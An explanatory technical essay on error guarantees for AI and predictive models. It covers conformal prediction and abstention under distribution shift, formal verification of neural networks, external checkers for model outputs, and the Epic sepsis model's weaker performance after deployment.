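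Such a sample can be small and still reveal the change in the office's mail. If the staff labelled 200 randomly chosen messages after changing their minds about newsletters, they would expect to find about 28 errors. A filter that still erred on 5% of messages would have less than one chance in 100,000 of making that many. With 28 errors in 200, the exact binomial upper bound on the error rate is about 19% at 95% confidence, and it requires no assumption about how the new mail relates to the old. The bound holds until the mail, or the staff's view of it, changes again.

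## Can each answer come with a guaranteed error rate?

A bound on a model's average error rate does little to help a doctor or loan officer judge a particular answer. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues began developing in the 1990s, gives a set of possible answers for each case and guarantees that a chosen share of these sets, such as 90%, will contain the right answer. It works with a model of any size and assumes only that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The guarantee is still an average over cases, and it can fail badly when conditions change.

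### Ranking the new case

The usual version, split conformal prediction, needs a calibration set of labelled cases that played no part in training. It also needs a score that is higher the worse an answer fits the model's prediction. A common choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to the answer. A developer who has 999 calibration cases and wants 90% coverage takes three steps:

1. Compute the score of the right answer in each of the 999 cases.
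2. Sort these scores and take the 900th smallest as the threshold.
3. For a new case, score every possible answer and return all those at or below the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.85, for example, the set contains every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 15%.

The proof is short. The set contains the right answer exactly when that answer's score is at or below the threshold. Add this score to the 999 others and sort all 1,000. Because the cases are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to land in any of the 1,000 positions, if there are no ties. It is at or below the 900th smallest calibration score exactly when it lands in one of the first 900, so the chance is 900/1,000, or 90%. Ties can only raise it. In general, with n calibration cases and a tolerated miss rate of α, the threshold is the kth smallest score, where

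k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With fewer than nine cases and a 90% target, k is larger than n, and the developer has to return every possible answer.

The proof doesn't depend on the model's accuracy, which affects only the size of the sets. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) calibrated eight small language models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question. Coverage averaged 90.2%, as the theorem requires, but the sets contained 6.2 to 7.8 options on average, depending on the model. On CommonsenseQA, an easier test with five options, the sets contained 1.4 to 2.6.

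### An average over cases

The 90% is an average over two random draws, the calibration set and the new case. An operator draws the calibration set only once, and coverage from then on depends on that draw. With 999 i.i.d. calibration cases, coverage will be between about 88% and 92% for 95% of possible calibration sets.

The average over new cases can also hide failures in a small group, as the spam filter's bound could for Welsh mail. Suppose a diagnostic model's sets contain the right answer for 95% of patients with common conditions but only 45% of patients with rare ones. If one patient in ten has a rare condition, the overall coverage is exactly 90%.

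Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee 90% coverage for every individual input unless it returns nearly everything. Suppose a method did so for every possible source. Take a new exam question with ten options, one of which is C. One possible source matches the real one except that, for questions almost identical to this one, the right answer is always C. Such questions are so rare that the calibration data would almost certainly look the same under both sources, so the method would behave the same way. Its set must contain C at least 90% of the time under the altered source, and therefore under the real one too. The same argument applies to the other nine options, so the set must contain at least nine options on average.

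Assuming that similar questions have similar answers would rule out the altered source, but that assumption would need to be justified. A more practical option is to define a few groups in advance, such as common and rare conditions, and calibrate each one separately. Each group with enough labelled cases then has its own guarantee.

### Deleting and flagging doubtful text

A chatbot has too many possible replies to list, so researchers guarantee other properties of generated text. One method, conformal language modeling, samples several replies and rejects the poor ones. As *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it, the guarantee is that the remaining set contains at least one acceptable reply at the target rate, but the user still has to work out which one.

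Conformal factuality produces a single reply by deleting doubtful claims. Software splits each calibration reply into claims and gives each one a confidence score, and a checker marks the false ones. For each reply, the developer records the highest score given to a false claim, since deleting every claim with that score or lower leaves only true claims. With 999 replies and a 90% target, the threshold is the 900th smallest of these recorded scores. The same proof as before shows that at least 90% of new replies will contain no false claims after filtering.

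High-scoring falsehoods in a minority of calibration replies can make the filter delete many true claims. If 100 of the 999 calibration replies contain a false claim that scores 0.95 or more, the threshold is at least 0.95, and the filter deletes every claim that scores less from every reply. A reply left empty still counts as free of false claims. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested the method on biographies, mathematics problems and search-engine questions, giving the model reference material. They found that strict factuality targets often left replies empty or too thin to be useful. They also point out that filtering can't add information missing from the original reply.

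Conformal risk control extends the idea from missed answers to any loss between 0 and 1 that can only fall as the threshold becomes more cautious. The developer chooses the least cautious threshold λ for which

(n/(n + 1)) R̂(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

R̂(λ) is the average loss on the n calibration cases. The extra 1/(n + 1) allows for the worst possible loss on the new case. For example, with 350 calibration documents and a 15% target, the system may miss an error in at most 51 of them.

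*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used this rule to flag unsupported sentences in medical summaries, leaving the text intact for a clinician to check. The target was for at most 15% of summaries to contain an unflagged unsupported sentence. On five document collections, the measured rate was 5.7% to 12.8%, and the system flagged 8% to 24% of sentences.

Finding what a summary had left out took much more reading. To be flagged for review, a source sentence had to pass two thresholds, one for importance and one for absence from the summary. The target was to miss at most 15% of true omissions per document on average. The measured miss rate was 2.0% to 10.4%, but clinicians would have had to review 26% to 72% of the source sentences. For one hospital's discharge summaries, they would have had to review 236 of about 359 sentences per patient.

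These results come from random splits of each collection, which make the calibration and test documents exchangeable by construction. A language model, GPT-5, supplied the labels, so the guarantee covers errors as labeled by GPT-5. Bedi and colleagues checked the system against clinicians' annotations of 46 documents, and it flagged 88% of the sentences that the clinicians considered unsupported. In a preliminary study of 75 reviews, the system raised the share of omissions that clinicians noticed from 50.4% to 79.0% without lengthening the reviews.

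### Declining to answer

In unattended deployment, nobody is available to choose from a set or check a flagged sentence. Selective prediction is better suited to this. The model answers only when its confidence is above a threshold and passes other cases to a person, and the guarantee limits the error rate among the answers it gives:

E[ℓ(f(x), y) | the model answers] ≤ α

The share of cases answered is often called coverage too, but *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) calls it "participation".

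Answering only when a conformal set contains a single option doesn't give the same guarantee. If half of the sets contain one option, and the 10% of sets that omit the correct answer are all among them, the model is wrong on 20% of the cases it answers.

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a direct way to choose the threshold. For each candidate threshold, the developer counts the errors among the calibration cases that the model would answer and computes an upper confidence bound on the error rate. If the model would answer 400 cases and get 20 wrong, the exact binomial bound is about 7.2% at 95% confidence, which meets a 10% target. The developer then picks the threshold that lets the model answer the most cases while keeping the bound within the target.

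Trying many thresholds and keeping the best one can invalidate the bound, just as reusing a test set can. A procedure called Learn-then-Test avoids this by testing the thresholds in an order fixed in advance, usually from strictest to most permissive, and stopping at the first one that fails. It can certify an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one it reaches passes the test, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

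Some abstention is unavoidable. Suppose a model is wrong on a share μ of all cases, which is above the target α. If it answers a share p, the errors among its answers make up at most αp of all cases. The cases it declines can account for at most 1 − p more. So μ ≤ αp + 1 − p, which means that the model must decline at least

(μ − α)/(1 − α)

of all cases. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, applied this limit to language models. A 72-billion-parameter model with an average error of 24% at picking out names in news text must decline at least 15.6% of cases to meet a 10% target. For a group of smaller models with an average error of 80% on a set of search-engine questions, the minimum is 78%.

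Reaching this limit requires a confidence score that ranks every wrong answer below every right one. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the share of cases that four real systems could answer with a certificate. The table's third column shows the limit calculated from their accuracy figures.

| System | Right when it answers everything | Most it could answer at 90% accuracy | Certified share at an 80% target | Certified share at a 90% target |
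|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model choosing software tools | 83% | 92% | 79% | 17% |
| Comment moderation | 89% | 99% | 100% | 97% |
| Skin-lesion classifier | 86% | 96% | 100% | 52% |
| Recommendation system | 76% | 84% | 65% | 32% |

The tool-calling model was only 7 points short of the 90% target, but it had to decline 83% of calls to meet it. Better confidence scores could avoid many of those refusals, and more labelled cases would help too. The number of cases needed depends heavily on the gap between the model's true error rate and the certified limit. Priye and colleagues calculate that a model with a 5% error rate on the questions it answers needs 179 answered calibration cases for an 80% chance of being certified at a 10% limit. Certifying fifty groups at once takes 450 cases in each group, or 13,407 in each if the true error rate is 9%.

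Kotte found the same difficulty in a larger set of tests, which covered six language models and eight datasets. Of 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and strict error target, the most successful method certified only 80. In most of the others, the model was wrong too often to begin with.

### The same questions at a different temperature

A conformal guarantee covers the whole procedure that produces the scores, including settings unrelated to the data. Doula and Mühlhäuser varied two such settings, numerical precision and temperature. Numerical precision is the number of bits used to store each weight, which operators reduce to save memory. Temperature controls how strongly a language model favors its most likely outputs. Halving the temperature squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, so options at 60%, 30% and 10% become 78%, 20% and 2%. A threshold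 set at the old temperature to include any option above 5% would now exclude the third, even if it is the right answer.

The researchers kept the deployed system at 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5, and calibrated it under each of eleven other combinations of settings. The questions and the trained models stayed the same. The target coverage was 90%, but on MMLU-Pro, average coverage across the eight models fell from 90.2% to 63.9%. With the worst calibration setting for each model, coverage averaged 50.8%.

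This was the hardest benchmark at the most sensitive temperature. Coverage on MMLU-Pro averaged 84.2% over four deployment temperatures. Average coverage was 82.7% on CommonsenseQA and close to the target on a set of phone commands. Some mismatches even raised coverage above the target. The models had between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, so the effect's size in much larger models is unknown, but the proof fails in the same way whenever the scores have a different distribution.

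An operator who controls the settings can recalibrate after changing them. One who doesn't know which settings will apply can calibrate under each possible setting and use the largest threshold. This restores the guarantee for all the settings used in calibration, but it enlarges the sets. For one model sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 categories, the average set grew from 3.5 categories to 6.0.

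### New subjects, new requests

Changes in the questions cause similar failures. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) calibrated 16 open models on one exam subject and tested them on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. Coverage fell well below the 90% target on some pairs for every model, and on more than half the pairs for several models. In Kotte's experiments, the error rate exceeded its target in 14 of 16 tests that applied a threshold calibrated on one dataset to another.

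In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) built a system that chooses from a list of options, such as the right department for a customer's message, and declines to answer when its predicted risk is too high. They certified its thresholds on familiar tasks and then tested it in nine changed settings, with three training runs each. The target was an error rate of at most 10% among the cases it answered.

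| Model | Share answered | Average error among answers | Tests above 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 33.3% | 5.2% | 4 of 27 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 60.1% | 6.2% | 6 of 27 |

The certificates were set at 90% confidence, so two or three failures in 27 would have been unsurprising even without a shift. The result is fairly good for conditions the guarantee doesn't cover, though Saeed and colleagues caution that the 27 tests share questions. The shortcut of answering whenever a conformal set has one option did much worse, with average errors of 24.5% for the smaller model and 12.1% for the larger.

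The system met the 5% error target on the shifted cases by abstaining on almost all of them, answering 0% with the smaller model and 1.4% with the larger one. Abstention also depends on the model being less confident when it is wrong, and often it wasn't. On banking requests and financial news, even the most confident 5% of the smaller model's choices were wrong 30% to 60% of the time. When Saeed and colleagues removed the right option from the list, so that any choice was an error, the system still answered about 60% of the time. They state that no guarantee is possible for shifts that the calibration data do not represent.

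### What a repair costs

Priye and colleagues tested repairs for two controlled shifts in a system that sorts customer requests, with a target of 90% accuracy among answered cases. In one, a label shift, they raised the share of requests that fitted none of the system's categories to 30%. Accuracy with the old threshold fell to 75.3%. Reweighting the calibration data with the true new proportions raised accuracy to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. When they estimated the proportions instead, it answered 68.7% of requests with 86.7% accuracy, below the target.

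The other was a concept shift, in which they left the requests unchanged but turned some of the system's confident right answers into wrong ones. Reweighting can't correct such a shift. With 5% of those answers altered, recalibrating on newly labelled cases restored accuracy to 91.3%, and the system answered 51.7% of requests. With 10% altered, no run produced a certificate, so the system declined every request.

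An operator also has to notice the problem before fixing it. Within 2,000 probes, a monitor that labelled 5% of traffic detected a 2.5% concept shift in only 11.3% of cases. By the time it raised an alarm, many wrong answers would already have taken effect.

### Weaker guarantees for changing data

Weighted conformal prediction keeps the original 90% guarantee under covariate shift. It weights each calibration case and the new case by q(x)/p(x), the same ratio an operator uses to reweight an old test. The threshold is the smallest score at which the calibration cases at or below it hold at least 90% of the total weight, including the new case's. If the new case has more than a ninth of the calibration cases' combined weight, no threshold is high enough, and the method returns every answer. The guarantee requires the exact weights, which Lin and colleagues consider impossible to estimate reliably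 for raw text because prompts vary in too many ways.

The paper's own version converts each prompt into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, then trains a classifier to distinguish old prompts from new ones, which gives approximate weights. To prevent one unusual prompt from forcing the method to return every possible answer, it replaces the new prompt's weight with the largest calibration weight. On the exam subjects, the method raised median coverage for all 16 models, with modestly larger sets, and it helped most where ordinary conformal prediction had performed worst. It needs a batch of unlabelled prompts from the new subject. The guarantee is now 90% minus a gap that depends on how differently the scores behave in the two subjects, and nobody can measure that gap without labels from the new subject.

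The gap comes from a more general result by Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues (2023), which does not require exchangeability or a particular type of shift. The developer fixes a weight between 0 and 1 for each calibration case, perhaps giving less to older ones. Coverage is then at least

1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢ dᵢ

Here w̃ᵢ is the weight of case i divided by 1 plus the sum of all the weights, and dᵢ is the total variation distance between the data in their original order and the data with case i and the new case swapped. Under exchangeability every dᵢ is zero, so the bound reduces to the ordinary guarantee. If the cases are independent and each one's source is within 0.02 of the new case's source in total variation, every dᵢ is at most 0.04, so coverage is at least 86%. The bound also covers concept shift, but using it requires a justified limit on how far the source has moved.

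Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, replaces assumptions about the source with feedback. After each case, the operator learns whether the set contained the right answer and adjusts the miss rate used for the next threshold:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

The target miss rate is α, errₜ is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.009, which makes the next set larger. A success raises αₜ by 0.001, so nine successes cancel one miss.

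Adding up all the adjustments over T cases shows that the total number of misses differs from αT by exactly (α₁ − αₜ₊₁)/γ, taking t = T. The numerator stays small, because the method returns every answer once αₜ falls to zero and none once it reaches 1. It follows that

|share of misses − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT)

If α₁ is also 0.1, the right-hand side is 91/T. After 1,000 cases the share of misses is within 9.1 percentage points of the target, and after 9,100 it is within 1 point. The bound holds for any sequence of cases, even one that an adversary chooses.

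The result limits only the long-run share of misses. The misses can all come just after a change, and a method that returned every possible answer 90% of the time and no answer the rest of the time would also satisfy it. The operator must also learn the right answer to each case, preferably before the next one arrives. A shop forecasting tomorrow's sales gets that feedback every evening, but a lender may have to wait years for it.

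## Can a network's behaviour be proved, or its outputs checked?

Formal verification aims at a worst-case guarantee. A program called a verifier tries to prove that a network's output meets a specified condition for every input in a specified region. The proof doesn't depend on where the data comes from or how common each input is, so it remains valid under covariate shift within the region, but it doesn't cover inputs outside the region.

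For an image classifier, the usual property to prove is local robustness, which means that the network gives a known photograph's correct label to every image that differs from it by at most ε in each pixel value. Testing can't prove this, because there are too many such images to check. Gokavarapu and colleagues warn that a network isn't necessarily robust just because an attack found no misclassified image, since a better search might have found one.

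### An interval through two neurons

Many networks consist of ReLU neurons. Each computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero if it isn't. Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and two neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), output z = h₁ + h₂

Suppose the property to prove is that z never exceeds 2.5. The simplest method passes intervals through the network. Each sum lies between −2 and 2, so each neuron outputs something between 0 and 2, and z lies between 0 and 4. The property is true, since the real maximum of z is 2, but this bound is too loose to prove it. The interval calculation allows both neurons to reach 2 together, but h₁ = 2 requires x₂ = 1 and h₂ = 2 requires x₂ = −1.

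Intervals lose such connections at every layer, and the losses compound. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) replaced tighter bounds with intervals in parts of the calculation for networks that recognise handwritten digits. The change made almost no difference with two layers of 256 neurons, but it moved the output bounds by up to 5.6 with four layers and by up to 792 with six.

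A method called CROWN keeps track of the inputs by using straight lines. For a sum s between −2 and 2, ReLU(s) never rises above the line s/2 + 1. Adding the lines for the two neurons gives

z ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2

The x₂ terms cancel, so z is at most 3. This is closer, but still above 2.5. Branch-and-bound tools finish the job by splitting the problem according to which neurons are active:

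| x₁ + x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | Output z | Largest possible z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 2x₁ | 2 |
| Positive | Zero or negative | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| Zero or negative | Positive | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| Zero or negative | Zero or negative | 0 | 0 |

The output never exceeds 2, which proves the property. With n undecided neurons there can be 2ⁿ cases. Tools split only where the bounds are too loose, and they process thousands of cases at once on graphics processors. But the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, and every known method that always reaches an answer can take exponential time. A tool that stops at the straight-line bounds is much faster and never certifies a false property, but it often returns "unknown".

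### How far the tools reach

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, compared thirteen verifiers. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with branch-and-bound. On the main track it settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The problems included these:

| Network | Parameters | Property | Time limit per problem |
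|---|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance advice for aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Acceptable advice over ranges of five flight variables | 116 seconds |
| Filters for sentences sent to a chatbot | 4,000 | Same category for everything near a known sentence | 20 seconds |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same label when each pixel value changes by up to 1/255 | 100 seconds |
| VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 | 138 million | Same label after changes to between one pixel and the whole image | 20 minutes on average |

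VGG-16 accounted for only 18 of the problems, so the overall success rate of 94% doesn't show that the tools can handle the largest networks. The vision transformers had two or three layers and were about 60% accurate on CIFAR-10 photographs, and their designers had simplified them to make verification easier.

Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. One network in the competition, trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255 in every pixel value, classified 57% of CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly, whereas the ordinary network that Bazinet and colleagues studied got about 94% right. For 35% of the photographs, α,β-CROWN could prove that the first network's label stayed correct under all changes of that size or smaller. Across six networks trained this way, α,β-CROWN still ran out of time on 5% of 60,000 problems, with a limit of 1,000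 seconds per problem.

Transformers are harder to verify because attention multiplies uncertain quantities and makes each token's share depend on all the others. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) describe the field as "at a very early stage". They tested models with up to six layers and allowed changes to the numbers representing a single word. In *Vertex-Softmax*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) solved one step of the attention calculation exactly and quickly. Their method raised the share of correctly classified images that could be certified from 20% to 78% for a small model that tells handwritten zeros from ones, with changes of 0.03 per pixel value. With all ten digits, the share rose from 0.1% to 1.2%.

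The largest language model in this recent work is GPT-2, which dates from 2019. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether GPT-2's first choice of next token stays the same under tiny changes to the numbers representing a prompt. The researchers certified that this token would stay ahead of the other 19 leading candidates for 45 of 50 prompts, but ahead of the whole vocabulary for only 20. Each prompt took about 18 seconds. By the paper's calibration, changes of this size are 3% to 7% of what it takes to swap one token for its nearest neighbour, so the certified region contains no other actual text. The results are also weaker than a complete proof, because the researchers estimated one error term by sampling and then doubled it for safety.

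### Adding noise and taking a vote

Randomized smoothing gives up certainty in order to handle larger networks. In the version that Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published in 2019, the operator makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common label. A small change to the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so it can't change the vote much. If a share p of all possible noisy copies gets the winning label, and p is more than half, then no change smaller than

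R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16. The operator estimates p from a sample of noisy copies, using the same exact binomial bound as for a held-out test, so the guarantee holds at a stated confidence, such as 99.9%.

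The method works with any network that the operator can run thousands of times per image. The guarantee covers the voting procedure, not the original network, and the noise reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified the correct label for 49% of test images against changes of size 0.5. A change of that size, spread evenly over the 150,528 values in a standard ImageNet picture, alters each value by about a third of one brightness level on a scale from 0 to 255.

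### Proofs built on an explanation

Another approach is to prove a network's average accuracy without sampling. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained one-layer transformers to return the largest number in a short list. For lists of four numbers, each with 64 possible values, a computer can find the exact accuracy by running the network on all 17 million possible lists, but this soon becomes impossible as the lists get longer.

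Working out how the network does the task made a shorter proof possible. The network gives more attention to larger numbers, then copies the number that received the most attention to the output. A program can check from the weights how strong each effect is and count the lists for which the two together guarantee the right answer. This count gives a lower bound on accuracy over every possible list. More faithful explanations of the network gave tighter bounds.

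The main obstacle was the part of the weights that the explanation left out, because the proof has to assume that each unexplained piece does as much harm as possible, and these allowances add up. The models also lacked the small networks that follow attention in an ordinary transformer. Later in 2024, Wilson Wu and colleagues applied the method to small networks that compute group operations, a generalization of clock arithmetic. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, isolates the part of a transformer responsible for a narrow task and uses an automatic solver to check claims about it over a finite set of inputs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to test explanations. This is their more realistic use at present, because nobody can yet list the possible inputs to a chatbot or define the right answer to each.

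### What the property leaves out

One set of problems in the 2026 competition used networks that read road signs. For each network, the properties covered changes of up to 15 brightness levels to three German photographs. One of these networks was 96% accurate on German signs, 88% on Belgian signs and 82% on Chinese signs. Proving every property in the set would not have revealed that drop, because a photograph of a Chinese sign differs from any German photograph by far more than the properties allow. Similarly, a proof about small changes to one hospital's slides doesn't cover slides that another hospital has stained differently.

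Researchers have tried to define more realistic regions. One benchmark covers changes in camera position, but only of about a hundredth of a millimetre. Another uses a second network to generate slanted versions of a handwritten digit, and the verifier must show that the classifier labels all of them correctly. The proof covers only the slanted digits the second network generates, which may differ from the ones people write.

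The sentence filters have a similar gap. A separate language model converts each sentence into 30 numbers, and the proof covers a box around the numbers for a known sentence and its paraphrases. The verifier doesn't check the language model, which could place a new paraphrase outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. It could also place a sentence with a different meaning inside the box, and the proof would then guarantee that the filter puts that sentence in the wrong category.

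Verification is much more useful when a few physical quantities describe every relevant situation. The aircraft networks take five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and engineers can state what advice is acceptable for whole ranges of those inputs. A proof over those ranges also covers unfamiliar combinations. Good behaviour in the world can't be written as a condition on a network's output, because it depends on what happens after the output takes effect.

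### Adding a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues (2024), proposes to fill that gap with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or that the chance of a violation is below some limit. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme based on this idea.

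Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof applies to symbols, and that nobody can model the most worrying threats in enough detail. Proving that a new molecule won't harm people, for example, would require a reliable model of the human body and accurate measurements of its starting state. A proof based on a wrong model could create false confidence.

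Supporters reply that a world model can be cautious without being complete. Where the modellers don't know how a patient or a power grid will respond, they can include a range of responses and require safety under all of them. Monitors can compare events with the model's predictions and hand control to a simpler backup system when the two differ. AI systems could write much of the model and the proof, leaving people to review the assumptions. This is a good reply for a power grid, where engineers already have detailed models and safe fallback states. It is much weaker for a general assistant, because requiring safety under everything people might do with its advice would probably rule out most useful advice.

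Verifiers can already handle small versions of the scheme. The 2026 competition included nine control tasks on systems described by two to six variables. Each network had 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and combined the controller, the equations of motion and a safety condition. The tools had to show that a system starting in a safe state would remain in one. A separate task about keeping a drone stable replaced the equations of motion with a small neural network trained to approximate them. Any proof therefore applies to the approximation, and someone still has to measure how closely it matches the real drone.

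### Checking the answer

Verifiers can be wrong too. In the 2026 competition, one established tool returned 94 results that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and another returned 58. The organizers can check a claimed counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no such check for a claim that no counterexample exists. They eventually want tools to supply proofs that a separate program can check. Such proofs would also help users trust Vibecheck, the second-placed tool, which its developers wrote in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. Ladner and colleagues recorded no incorrect results from Vibecheck, but that doesn't prove it will be correct on other problems.

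The same idea works for answers from any untrusted model. In mathematics, a model can write its proof in a formal language such as Lean, where a small program called the kernel checks every step. If the kernel is sound, an accepted proof establishes the theorem, even if the model produced it by luck. This guarantee applies to each accepted proof, so it holds however the mix of questions changes. The model may still fail to find a proof, so the share of questions it can answer remains uncertain.

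Plans can also be checked. For the block-stacking puzzles that Carchidi discusses, a short program can simulate each move, confirm that the rules allow it, and compare the final stacks with the goal, whether the plan came from a language model or from the conventional planner Fast Downward. If a model finds a correct plan on 60% of independent attempts, five attempts will include at least one correct plan about 99% of the time, and the checker will reject the incorrect ones. Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues (2024) proposed pairing language models with checkers in this way and returning the errors to the model so that it can try again. Where a planner like Fast Downward can solve the whole problem, there is little reason to use a language model. A language model is more useful for translating a request in ordinary language into a formal problem, but the checker can't confirm that the translation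 is right.

Lean has the same weakness. Its natural numbers have no negatives, so it defines 3 − 5 as 0, and a careless formal statement can be true for reasons unrelated to the intended theorem. Similarly, if a specification for a sorting function requires only that the output be in increasing order, a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require the output to contain exactly the same items as the input.

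Most software has tests instead of a full specification, and tests cover only the cases someone thought to include. In 2023, Jiawei Liu and colleagues added about 80 times as many tests to HumanEval, a popular set of programming problems. Language models' measured success rates fell by up to 29%, because the original tests had accepted many wrong programs.

Repeated attempts make an imperfect checker less reliable. Suppose a model solves a hard problem correctly once in 100 attempts, and the checker accepts every right answer and rejects 99% of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, it will accept 100 right answers and 99 wrong ones. A user who keeps trying until the checker accepts something will therefore get a wrong answer about half the time.

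Checkers can also become outdated. A program that checks tax returns against last year's rules will approve returns that are now wrong, so concept shift affects the checker too. Cryptographic methods can prove that a cloud company ran a particular model on a particular input, but the answer may still be wrong.

For many uses of large models, no adequate checker exists. A program can confirm that a medical summary quotes its source accurately, but not that it includes everything the next doctor needs. A second language model can judge whether the summary is complete, but someone must measure that model's error rate on labelled cases, under the same assumptions as any other test. A bank can check instantly that a loan approval follows its written policy, but it must wait to learn whether the borrower will repay.

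## How have predictive models failed after deployment?

Some predictive models have failed because conditions changed after deployment, while others did badly from the start because people had adopted them based on a score that measured the wrong thing. The best-known medical case did not involve a large neural network.

### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells record-keeping software to many American hospitals, released a model to warn of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model was a penalized logistic regression, which adds up weighted entries from a patient's record and converts the total into a risk score.

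Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The AUROC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In June 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019 and found an AUROC of 0.63. The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five. Of those patients, 12% had sepsis, and the model missed two-thirds of all patients with sepsis. Wong told MedCity News (2021) that the model added little to usual clinical practice.

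The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the discrepancy to how Epic developed the model. Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated each case from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model also used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so that input can raise the AUROC without warning anyone earlier. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition of sepsis was imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

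The model's performance also depended on which patients a hospital treated. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists results from nine other hospitals, where the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

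Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and each hospital system can retrain it on its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four systems that had retrained it this way. They set the alert threshold at each system to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Hospital system | AUROC | Threshold needed (scores run from 0 to 100) | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
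|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86. Michigan's result was slightly below that range, Oregon's was within it and the other two were above it. The new version beat the old one at all four systems, but the threshold still doesn't transfer between them. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. The test also left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, and at Michigan these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases.

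An alert can also prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which count towards the definition of sepsis that the researchers used, so a live model can help make its own predictions come true. Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis, which makes a large effect unlikely. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided this problem by running the new version silently on 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals. They detected no decline in performance between March and August 2024. But with the same model and patients, the AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. The change of definition could therefore explain much of the original model's apparent collapse.

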